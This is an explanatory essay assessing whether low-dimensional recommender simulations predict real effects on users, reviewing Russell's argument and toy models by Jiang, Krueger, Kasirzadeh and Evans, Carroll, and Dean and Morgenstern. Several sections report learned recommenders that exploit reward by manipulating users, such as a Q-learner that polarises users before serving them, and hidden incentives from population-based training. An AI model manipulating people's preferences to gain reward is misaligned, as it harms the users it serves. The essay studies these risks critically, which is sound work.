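# Do recommender-system simulations with few preference dimensions predict effects on real users?

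## Preferences, recommendations and what it means to predict an effect

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items a person sees on a service such as YouTube, Spotify or Amazon, usually by predicting what the person will click, watch or buy. These systems respond to people's tastes, but it is harder to tell whether they also change them. Much of the worry that they do rests on simulations that use only one or two numbers to represent everything a user likes.

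The best-known version of the worry is in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the system presents. He thinks the solution for such an algorithm is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people things they already like to click on. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making people more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

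In a 2021 post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but questioned whether any system does so now. Making people more predictable seems hard, and Freitas-Groff expected any gain from doing so to be swamped by noise and by the much easier gains from showing people what they already want.

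In the later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell states the mechanism as firmly as before: content-selection algorithms "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable". But Russell now says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. Freitas-Groff's question was about the mechanism too.

### From candidates to clicks and back

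The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a short explainer, divides a recommender's work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation reduces what remains, sometimes billions of items, to a manageable pool using a method that needs little computation. Ranking gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment, and re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source. The result is an ordered list that researchers call a slate. The user then chooses something from it or leaves. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, adds that most social media systems score an item based on how similar users responded to similar items.

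X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published enough of its code to make this concrete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the timeline a user sees. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. For each one a model predicts 15 probabilities: that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The score, before some later adjustments, is a weighted sum,

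score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₅P₁₅,

where each P is the probability of one kind of engagement and each w is the weight X gives it. The weights in the public code all default to zero, and X has not released the values it runs with. Outsiders can therefore see which responses X predicts but not which ones it rewards. The documentation that X (2026) published for a newer version in May keeps the weighted sum, with negative weights for responses such as blocking or muting an author.

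What the user does next becomes training data. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes production models that engineers update continuously with fresh feedback. Its test imitates this by training on 47 consecutive batches of data, with 2.6 million training examples in each, and starting every round from the model that the previous round produced. In this feedback loop, recommendations shape users' behaviour, and the system retrained on that behaviour makes the next recommendations. The data are therefore never a neutral record of taste, because users can't click on posts they were never shown.

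Russell's argument depends a good deal on how far ahead the system looks. A myopic recommender picks the item with the best immediate expected response. A long-horizon recommender maximises engagement summed over many future steps, and engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. Only a long-horizon system has a direct incentive to give up a click today to make the user more likely to click next month. X's formula is myopic in form because it adds up predicted responses to the current post, though X might still set the weights according to what keeps people coming back. Myopic systems can also affect users without having an incentive to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, cites earlier work in which myopic systems influence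 users in systematically undesirable ways.

### Tastes as lists of numbers

To reason about any of this, researchers need a way to write down what somebody likes. The standard way, which Carroll and colleagues also use, is to describe a user by a vector u, a list of d numbers, and an item by a vector x of the same length. The value of the item to the user is the dot product

u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d.

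Each of the d positions is a preference dimension.

Suppose d = 2, with the first number standing for politics and the second for food. A user with u = (0.6, 0.8) likes both, but likes food somewhat more. The slate has three items: a campaign speech, x = (1, 0); a bread recipe, x = (0, 1); and a documentary about the politics of school dinners, x = (0.7, 0.7). The speech is worth 0.6 to this user and the recipe 0.8. The documentary is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98, so it comes first.

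People do not always choose the item they value most, so a model also needs a rule for how they choose. A common one, the logit rule, makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to e raised to the power β(u·x), where β measures how reliably the user chooses the item with the higher value. With β = 1, the user picks the speech 27% of the time, the recipe 33% and the documentary 40%. With β = 4, the documentary's share rises to 59%. Russell's predictable user has a high β in this notation, and a simulation can formalise his claim by making β depend on u, so that the recommender can gain by changing the user's preferences.

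Some platforms represent users and posts in a similar way. In X's current design, one neural network turns a user's history into a vector and another turns every post into a vector. From accounts the user doesn't follow, the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's vector. Even the miniature model that X released for people to try uses vectors of 256 numbers. But a platform uses its vectors to predict clicks, and the individual numbers need not mean anything, whereas in a simulation u stands for the preference itself. How many numbers it would take to describe a real person's tastes is an empirical question, and it would be surprising if the answer were two.

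The dot product is also restrictive, whatever the number of dimensions. The user above likes politics and food, so the school dinners documentary has to rank first, even though many people who enjoy both subjects would find the mixture dull. The *X-Rec Technical Report* makes essentially the same criticism of matching with one vector per user, a method it calls widely adopted in industry. A single vector easily ends up between several interests, near items that satisfy none of them. TikTok instead generates several vectors for each user and searches around each.

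### Exposure, behaviour, preference and attitude

A report that a recommender "changed" its users might refer to any of four things. Exposure is what the system shows people. Behaviour is what they do with it, such as clicking, watching or buying. Preference is what a person would choose with the options held fixed, which u represents in the model. Attitude is what a person thinks or feels about something, such as a political party, and researchers usually measure it by asking.

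These are easy to confuse, and the most tempting mistake is to treat a change in behaviour as a change in preference. If a second campaign speech replaces the recipe on the slate shown to the earlier user with u = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the user picks a speech 58% of the time, up from 27%, even though u has not changed. If the slate instead stays the same and the user comes to care more about politics, so that u becomes (0.8, 0.6), the speech's share rises only to 33%. The numbers are invented, but they show how an analyst who recorded the choices and ignored the slates could mistake a change in the slate for a large change in preference.

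Changing a real menu has a similar effect. In *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales*, Becker, Garnett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in six English workplace canteens. Each day, managers replaced one meat or fish dish with a vegetarian one, keeping the number of dishes the same and telling customers nothing. Over 26,170 meals, the odds that a customer bought a vegetarian meal rose by 41%. Becker and colleagues suggest that this could happen without any change in taste, because when more of the dishes are vegetarian, the one a customer likes best that day is more likely to be vegetarian. They also mention social norms, attention and price, and we cannot tell from the sales figures which of these explanations is right.

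A trial in a Dijon canteen provides a little more evidence, because the researchers also asked students how much they liked their food. *Effects of increasing the availability of vegetarian options on main meal choices* (Arrazat, Cambriels and colleagues, 2024) reports that doubling the vegetarian share of main dishes from 24% to 48% raised the odds of choosing a vegetarian dish by a factor of about 2.6. Students' average liking for the dish they had chosen went from 4.09 to 4.13 on a five-point scale, and only 6% said in a final questionnaire that they had noticed the menu change. These results fit the idea that behaviour changed a lot and preferences hardly at all, but they don't prove it, because rating a chosen dish is not the same as ranking the dishes on a fixed menu. The direct test would be to restore the old menu and see whether students returned to their old choices, which neither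 trial did.

Behaviour can be a misleading guide to preferences even when the available options stay the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. In their model, an impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes, and a reflective self decides whether the session is worth having. Longer sessions would mean happier users if the impulsive self played no part, but because it does, they can go with either more welfare or less. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. The vector u, as simulations normally use it, is much closer to the impulsive self, and Carroll and colleagues concede that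 what they call preferences is a hidden variable behind momentary behaviour. A simulated shift in u is therefore a shift in what someone would pick, which may not be what they would want on reflection.

Platforms have begun to collect users' stated preferences as well as their behaviour. Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, observes that watch time cannot reliably distinguish a video someone enjoyed from one that frightened them or one they were checking for accuracy. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes controls that Meta announced for Facebook in October, which let people say in their own words what they want to see. Meta combines those instructions with its existing signals, so people's past clicks still influence what they are shown.

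It is also hard to separate a change in preferences from a change in information. Freitas-Groff points out that a system may introduce someone to a YouTube channel they didn't know about, after which they reliably click on its videos. Their behaviour has become more predictable, but by Freitas-Groff's definition their preferences are the same, because a change in preferences is a change in what people want when both their information and their surroundings are held constant. A looser test holds only the options fixed, and by that test the person's preferences have changed. Few experiments could apply the stricter test, because watching a video nearly always gives the viewer some new information.

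### Compared with what?

Tastes also change without a recommender's influence. Trattner describes somebody whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. They read everything about it for two weeks, then lose interest when the results are reassuring. In a before-and-after study of this person's reading, either the rise or the fall in interest might be mistaken for a recommender's effect.

An induced preference shift is therefore a difference between two outcomes, only one of which happens. It is u(R) − u(B), where u(R) is the user's vector after three months with recommender R, and u(B) is what it would have been after three months with some alternative B. Subtracting the user's starting vector from u(R) instead would also count changes that would have happened under B. Suppose that during an election, a user moves substantially towards politics, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). If the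 same user would have reached (0.75, 0.66) under B, the recommender's contribution is (0.05, −0.06), and the election caused most of the move.

Becker and colleagues took the same precaution with the canteens by checking matched sites where the menu had not changed. The odds of a vegetarian purchase there fell by about 10%, which could be due to chance, so a general turn towards vegetarian food could not explain the rise at the trial sites.

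The unchanged site is less obvious for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with the same user given access to all content and the ability to process it, which is impossible. They instead use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the changes under it "natural" preference shifts. Other studies might use a chronological feed, last month's version of the algorithm, or no account at all. Different baselines can give different answers about the same system, so a claim that a recommender shifts preferences is incomplete without a stated baseline.

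No one can observe the same person under both R and B, so an experiment randomly assigns people to one or the other and compares the groups to estimate the average effect. That average can be near zero even when people move in opposite directions. Users differ in what they like and how they respond, and a model in which everyone follows the same rule will not show when those differences matter.

### Three grades of prediction

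A simulation may predict only that an effect can occur, which one well-built example is enough to establish. A more demanding prediction specifies the effect's direction, such as towards the extremes or the middle, and whether it will reach everyone or only heavy users. The most demanding prediction specifies how large the effect will be on a real service, compared with a stated alternative.

In the canteens, a simple assumption predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If customers pick their favourite dish from the menu, offering more vegetarian dishes should lead to more vegetarian meals, and it did in both countries. The odds rose by 41% in England and 157% in Dijon, but predicting those figures would also require knowing the menus, how much they changed, and what the customers liked in the first place.

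Carroll and colleagues chose to simulate a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. They warn that not every real setting has that property and that their results might not carry over to real users. Such a simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is. Russell, in his remarks about fascism and NATO, claimed that the effect was very large. Freitas-Groff accepted that it could exist in principle but doubted that it was big enough in current systems to stand out from the noise. A year after Freitas-Groff's post, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree to which undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

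## Toy models in which a recommender moves its users

The simulations behind the worry about manipulation are small enough to describe almost completely. Each is a toy model whose users follow rules that researchers wrote by hand rather than estimated from data. The researchers also chose how many numbers describe a person's tastes, how many people there are, and how seeing an item affects those tastes. The last choice matters most, and in some of these models the recommender does surprisingly little.

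### Interest that feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a single user, who has one number μ(a) for each item a. The number is large and positive if the item interests them and negative if they dislike it. The main simulation has 100 items, so the user formally has 100 preference dimensions. But the items are independent, so coming to love cookery programmes doesn't change the user's interest in gardening. The model is more accurately described as 100 copies of a one-dimensional model.

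At each step the recommender shows five items. The user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ = 0 and 73% when μ = 1. A click then changes the user's interest in that item by a small amount δ, and a failure to click changes it by −δ. Each item has its own fixed δ. If P is the probability of a click, the expected change from one showing is

δ(2P − 1).

When δ is positive, this expression is positive for any μ above zero and negative for any μ below zero. Someone who starts out mildly interested will probably click, become slightly more interested, and be more likely to click next time. Someone who starts out mildly uninterested will probably become less interested and less likely to click.

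Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting point is certain to exceed any bound eventually, even if the interests then come back. Interests are strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any bound. For an item that the recommender shows forever, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest be no larger than some maximum, and that the average change be at least some fixed amount, upward when interest is very high and downward when it is very low.

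Weak degeneracy is easy to satisfy. If δ is negative, the user tires of whatever they click on, and their interest tends back towards zero. But an extremely unlikely run of choices will eventually carry it past any given bound, which is enough to meet the definition. Jiang and colleagues drew each δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that interest in every item in the simulation goes to plus or minus infinity, but their theorem about strong degeneracy covers only the items with a positive δ, about half of them.

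In a simpler version of the model, also in the paper, interest starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + k after each showing. After 50 showings, interest reaches about 117 if k = 0.1 and falls to about 0.005 if k = −0.1. The recommender does the same thing in both cases, and only the user's response differs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that whether interests degenerate depends on the user's internal dynamics, and that the recommender can only speed the process up or slow it down.

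The choice of recommender can change the speed a good deal, though. The fastest of the five compared had access to every item's δ and always served the items with the highest values. The next fastest had access to the user's current interests and served the top five items. Two standard learning algorithms, which balance proven items against untried ones, were slower, and a recommender that picked items at random was by far the slowest. Under all of them except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Adding a little noise to the recommender that used the user's current interests made things worse, because it then sometimes showed faster-growing items.

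Even random recommendation eventually led to degeneration, which complicates the choice of baseline. In this model, an induced preference shift measured against a random recommender would be the difference in how fast two users' preferences become extreme. A before-and-after study would attribute movement to the random recommender that any repeated exposure would cause.

The remedies that worked best were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, at a rate that doesn't fall over time. The loop depends on the same item coming back repeatedly, so a steady supply of new items can break it. However, Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category, so the constant supply of new videos on video platforms may not count as new items if, like another football clip, they belong to existing categories.

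### Users who become easier to predict

Besides a feedback loop, Russell's argument requires that the system gain from changing people and that its training lead it to exploit that gain. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the last of these requirements in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the mix of an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by causing a shift that leaves it with more predictable users.

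The first test by Krueger and colleagues has no users. A learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. A learner trained in the ordinary way predicts zero for both. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving learners were often ones that predicted the second number badly and, as a result, predicted the first number well. This happened without any learner looking ahead, because the copying procedure favoured learners whose past predictions had made their present task easier.

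The news simulation applies the same idea to ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has ten numbers for its interests, and a further number, loyalty, that governs how often users of that type turn up. When the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, two things change for the type of user who sees it:

- loyalty goes up by 0.03 times that type's interest in the article;
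- interest in that type of article goes up by 0.003, after which all ten interests shrink or stretch so that the vector has length 1.

Because of the rescaling, more interest in one topic always means relatively less in the others. Interest in the top article always rises, whether or not anyone clicks on it. Krueger and colleagues justify this rise with the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have met before. That finding is about belief, so applying it here requires the further assumption that believing a story makes people want more like it.

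The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will choose. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 networks at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. But below about 60% accuracy, networks trained this way caused less shift than the others. A remedy that rotated learners among separate copies of the environment worked well in the simple test but failed in this one.

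After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because types who see articles they love become a larger share of the audience than types who see articles they care little about. An analyst who looked only at the platform's averages would see tastes converge, even though many of the people with other tastes had stopped coming. The term "induced preference shift" doesn't cover this effect, because it refers to a change within a person.

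Krueger and colleagues stress that shift happens in their environment "by construction", and they call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". They tested whether changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of performance, would increase the shift. It did, as long as the initial mix of users was fairly even and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

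### A detour through the other side

The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, has an explicit long horizon. It makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The user's preferences are three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an item from each source. There are five users:

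| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The click probabilities change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposite side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the model multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing items by p, a random number that averages more than 1. The same rule applies to right-wing users who see left-wing items, and the centrist's probabilities never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from their own side would be unrealistic, although the formula in their appendix has a cap of 1. They based the increase on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing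 views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps updating an estimate of the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation. Its only information about a user is how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It has no access to the click probabilities or the users' labels. Over 30 steps there are just under two million possible records, few enough to keep in a table. With ten sources there would be about 47 trillion. A real platform would use a neural network to generalise across situations, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a table because Q-learning with a table provably converges on the best policy.

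For left-wing users, the learned policy has roughly three phases. In the first quarter of the session it mostly recommends left-wing and centrist items, which reveal the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly recommends right-wing items, which the user rarely clicks. In the second half it recommends left-wing items, which the user now clicks much more often. Right-wing users get the reverse. The centrist user, whose preferences no recommendation can change, gets items that suit those preferences. The same pattern appeared for users who were not in the training data, including an "extremely left" one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

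Arithmetic explains why anyone would recommend items that users don't want. The following is a simplified calculation and not a result from the paper. Take the strong left user, and suppose the recommender already knows who it is dealing with. If it always shows left-wing items, it can expect

30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks.

Suppose instead that ten right-wing items are enough to raise the user's left-wing click rate to the cap. The recommender then expects

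10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

More generally, if it takes n opposed items to reach the cap, the expected total is 0.1n + 0.75(30 − n), or 22.5 − 0.65n. This is 12.1 at n = 16 and 11.45 at n = 17, so the full detour is worthwhile if n is 16 or less.

The number of steps to saturation depends on p. If p is fixed, saturation in ten steps requires each opposed item to raise the left-wing click rate by about 6.5%, and saturation in 16 steps requires about 4%. The recommender can also stop before it reaches the cap. Replacing only the first left-wing item with a right-wing one gives 0.1 + 29 × 0.4p, which exceeds 12 if p is greater than about 1.026. So some manipulation is worthwhile if an opposed item makes this user 3% more likely to click on their own side's content, but none is at 2%. The stated condition that p averages more than 1 is consistent with both cases.

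The users also can't leave. Suppose each right-wing item had a 3% chance of making the strong left user close the app, while left-wing items had none. The ten-item detour would then produce slightly less than 12 clicks, and with a 5% chance it would produce only 9.8. Krueger and colleagues do include something like this. Their users are less likely to turn up if the service keeps showing them articles they care little about.

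Kasirzadeh and Evans define "user tampering" in terms of the recommender's policy. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is useful because it distinguishes a system that has learned to use its influence on preferences from one that merely has such influence.

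Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a much cruder recommender, which picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. It earned about as much reward as the Q-learning policy. They find this alarming, since repeated training kept arriving at the polarising policy even though a policy without deliberate polarisation was nearly as good. The result also gives some support to Freitas-Groff, who expected manipulation to add little to the gains from finding out what people already like. That support is only partial, because on average a third of the crude recommender's random items come from the opposing side, so it polarises some users by accident.

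### What the original users would have wanted

If a recommender changes what people want and then supplies it, its engagement figures will be high. Carroll and colleagues built a simulation to try to measure what those figures leave out. Each user's preference is a vector of two numbers with length fixed at 1, so it amounts to a single angle on a circle, which they divide into 36 bins of 10°. Items are also points on the circle, and the value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between them. The users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

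The incentive to manipulate comes from β, which measures how reliably a user chooses the more valuable item. Carroll and colleagues gave β a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If the feed's items are spread evenly around the circle, a user with β = 1 will choose items worth 0.45 to them on average, and a user with β = 4 will choose items worth 0.86. The same feed therefore yields nearly twice as much engagement from users at 270° as from users at 80°, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving users to 270°.

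The simulated users tend to shift towards preferences that they expect their next feed to satisfy, but they exaggerate what that feed will contain. If half of today's items are about chess and the rest are split equally between two other topics, they expect chess to make up 80% of the next feed. They then tend to shift towards liking chess, while still giving most of the weight to their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

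Under the random recommender, which provides the "natural" preference shifts, most users drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender instead gathered them around 270°, on the far side of the circle. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by valuing the items users chose under it according to three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The first score is ordinary engagement. They also trained penalised versions to maximise the equally weighted sum of the three scores.

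| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender gets 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But the items its users end up choosing have a total value of about zero under their initial preferences, and a slightly negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty mostly fixes this, but it also reduces the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

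The penalty applies to any shift away from the initial and natural preferences, even if the person has learned to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the two comparisons as a cautious way to flag shifts for a closer look. They don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

A real platform can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices, and used it to estimate how preferences would change under a new recommender. The network correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one, but its estimates for the unpenalised one were far too high. It estimated a score of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. The network made these errors even though it had been given the correct rule for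 how users choose, and a preference in the simulation is a single angle. Carroll and colleagues expect that real users, whose preferences change in more complicated ways, might require much more data and more varied data.

### Which results were assumptions

In all four models, the researchers assumed that exposure changes preferences. In most, they also assumed the incentive to exploit that change. If p were below 1, the detour in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model would be pointless. If β were the same all round the circle, moving users to 270° would not increase the recommender's reward in Carroll and colleagues' model.

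The researchers are open about designing their models to allow or encourage manipulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that they did not set out to model polarisation in detail, and that they wanted an environment in which a learner could discover tampering. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), followed up their work and went further by giving recommenders incentives designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

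A good defence of these models is that an existence proof does not need to be realistic. If someone claims that a system built only to collect clicks could never learn to change its users, one counterexample refutes the claim, even if it has only five users. The researchers also did not write the strategies into the programs. The Q-learning system learned from click counts alone to find out a user's politics, irritate the user for a while and then give them what they want. This defence perhaps works best for Krueger and colleagues, because their main finding is about training methods. Even if their simulated users are quite unlike real ones, an outer loop of selection can still bring out an incentive that ordinary training does not.

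This defence is limited, though, because the simulations prove only that if people respond to recommendations in a certain way, a capable enough learner will take advantage of it. They can't establish that people do respond that way. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's case, even the conditional claim is almost a matter of arithmetic, because their learner is guaranteed to approach the best policy, and a short calculation shows that this policy includes a detour when p is large enough.

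The rules also contradict one another. When a strongly left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the rule that Krueger and colleagues use raises the user's interest in right-wing articles, while the rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans use raises the user's interest in left-wing ones. The rule of Jiang and colleagues with a positive δ would probably lower the user's interest in right-wing articles, since they probably wouldn't click, and leave their interest in left-wing ones unchanged. Perhaps each rule is right about some users. But we can't use models that disagree about the effect of a single article to predict in which direction a real recommender will move its users, let alone how far.

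It is also unclear whether real recommenders meet the other half of the condition, which is a capable long-horizon learner. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta that improved performance on real services. But De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, in their tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed in production. If they are right, the most alarming results come from models of a kind of recommender that most people seldom use.

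### Newer models, often with the same single number

Carroll and colleagues hoped that researchers would move away from simulated users whose behaviour is written by hand. By their account, earlier work on preference shifts, including the other models here and a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, assumed that the rule by which preferences change was fully known. More recent work has often done the same. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps, with a recommender that uses likes, watch time and what is going viral. The platform is much more detailed than in any of the four models above, but each user is still one number, an opinion x between −1 and 1 on a single topic.

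When a user sees an item with stance s, they watch a fraction w of it, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xs)), and their opinion becomes

0.9 × [ws + (1 − w)x] + 0.1 × x₀,

where x₀ is the opinion they started with. Consider a user who starts at 0.2, only mildly in favour, and sees one item with a stance of 1. They watch 73% of it, and their opinion jumps to 0.73. Few people who have tried to change anyone's mind will recognise this. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with the 0.9 reduced to 0.2, in which case the same item moves the user to 0.32. They report smaller effects but similar patterns.

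The most interesting of those patterns is that polarisation depended on the number of stances available. With only two, one at each extreme, the population became extremely polarised. With three to nine, polarisation fell, usually because a single item went viral and drew everybody towards it. With 11 or more, the recommender could find something close to each person's existing opinion, and opinions hardly changed. Davidson and Ye point out that this reconciles two earlier models, one with two extreme articles, in which opinions became more extreme, and one with articles of every stance, in which the distribution of opinions did not change. They also suggest that a country with several parties would be much less polarised than one with two, which is a lot to conclude from the effect of adding a third stance to a simulation.

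Polarisation also depended on how the recommender weighted personal and viral content. It rose when each user's own history had more weight, especially in a population that started out moderate, and fell when viral content had more. An assumption again contributes to the result, because the model let only one item at a time go viral across the whole population, and that item usually had a neutral or nearly neutral stance. Davidson and Ye list this among the model's limitations and suggest letting different items go viral in different groups.

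Even so, their method is an improvement. They ran 50 simulations at each setting and varied the assumptions one at a time, so a reader can see where an effect reverses. Their results show more clearly than any of the four older models that the same basic rule of opinion change can produce either more polarisation or less.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) still treats a single-user model as a useful baseline, while *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) gives the members of a social network opinions on several topics at once. Other researchers have placed preferences on a sphere with any number of dimensions, or taken their rules for how preferences change from psychology. Recommenders themselves have long used many more numbers to represent each user.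 De Pasquale and colleagues put the usual length of a user's vector at between 20 and 100 in matrix factorisation, the method that became dominant around the Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2010.

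## What changes with more dimensions and more varied users

A system that keeps 20 to 100 numbers for each user can distinguish tastes that a toy model with one or two numbers has to merge. If the toy results depend on that merging, they should weaken as simulated users gain dimensions. Most of the toy models also change every user's preferences by the same rule, so a strategy that works on one simulated user tends to work on all of them, but real people probably vary more.

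### Preferences on a sphere

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed a model that works for any number of dimensions. A user's preference p and each item q are vectors of d numbers with length 1, so they are points on the surface of a sphere. The user's liking for an item is the dot product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. For vectors of length 1, this is also the cosine of the angle between them, and "overlap" is a convenient name for it. When the recommender shows q, the user's preference becomes

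p + η(p·q)q,

which the model then rescales to length 1. The number η measures how impressionable the user is. Users who like an item move towards it and users who dislike it move away, and stronger feelings produce a bigger push.

The earlier user scored 0.6 for politics and 0.8 for food. If η = 0.1, one campaign speech, q = (1, 0), moves this user to (0.66, 0.8), or (0.64, 0.77) after rescaling, so the user now likes speeches slightly more. The same speech would move someone who started at (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.64, 0.77) after rescaling, and that person would like speeches slightly less.

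Dean and Morgenstern prove that, for any number of dimensions d, a user who is shown the same item forever ends up at q if they liked it at all to begin with, and at −q if they disliked it. Their formula for the speed implies that each showing divides the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1 + η, regardless of d.

A recommender designed to maximize ratings therefore needs to learn very little about a user, even one with a hundred independent tastes. It only needs to find out whether the user likes one item even slightly, because recommending any such item repeatedly turns slight liking into strong liking. Dean and Morgenstern show that the total rating such a recommender loses, compared with perfect recommendations, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

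If a platform shows everyone the same item, the population splits into two opposite camps. With personalisation, each user sees the item nearest to their own preferences and moves to it, so users who started near the same item lose their differences. Dean and Morgenstern call this homogenisation within each neighbourhood of users "mode collapse". Whether the population as a whole polarises depends on which items are available.

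Dean and Morgenstern also looked for a recommender that doesn't shift users' preferences. Showing the nearest item doesn't achieve this, but a random mixture of items can. Suppose two items lie 30° either side of the user's preferences and the recommender shows them equally often. Their pulls cancel on average, and if the user drifts towards one, the mixture tends to bring them back. If the items lie 60° either side, a small drift grows until the user likes one item and dislikes the other. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee relies on two strong assumptions, that the recommender knows the user's original preferences and that the user becomes less impressionable over time.

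*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about a recommender that learns users' preferences as it goes. The more it relies on the preferences it has already learned, instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise users.

### How much two directions overlap

The number of dimensions, d, affects the starting angle, although it doesn't appear in the formula for speed. The squares of the d coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, each square has the same average, which must be 1/d. The overlap between two random directions is the coordinate of one along the other, so the mean squared overlap is also 1/d, and a typical overlap is about 1/√d.

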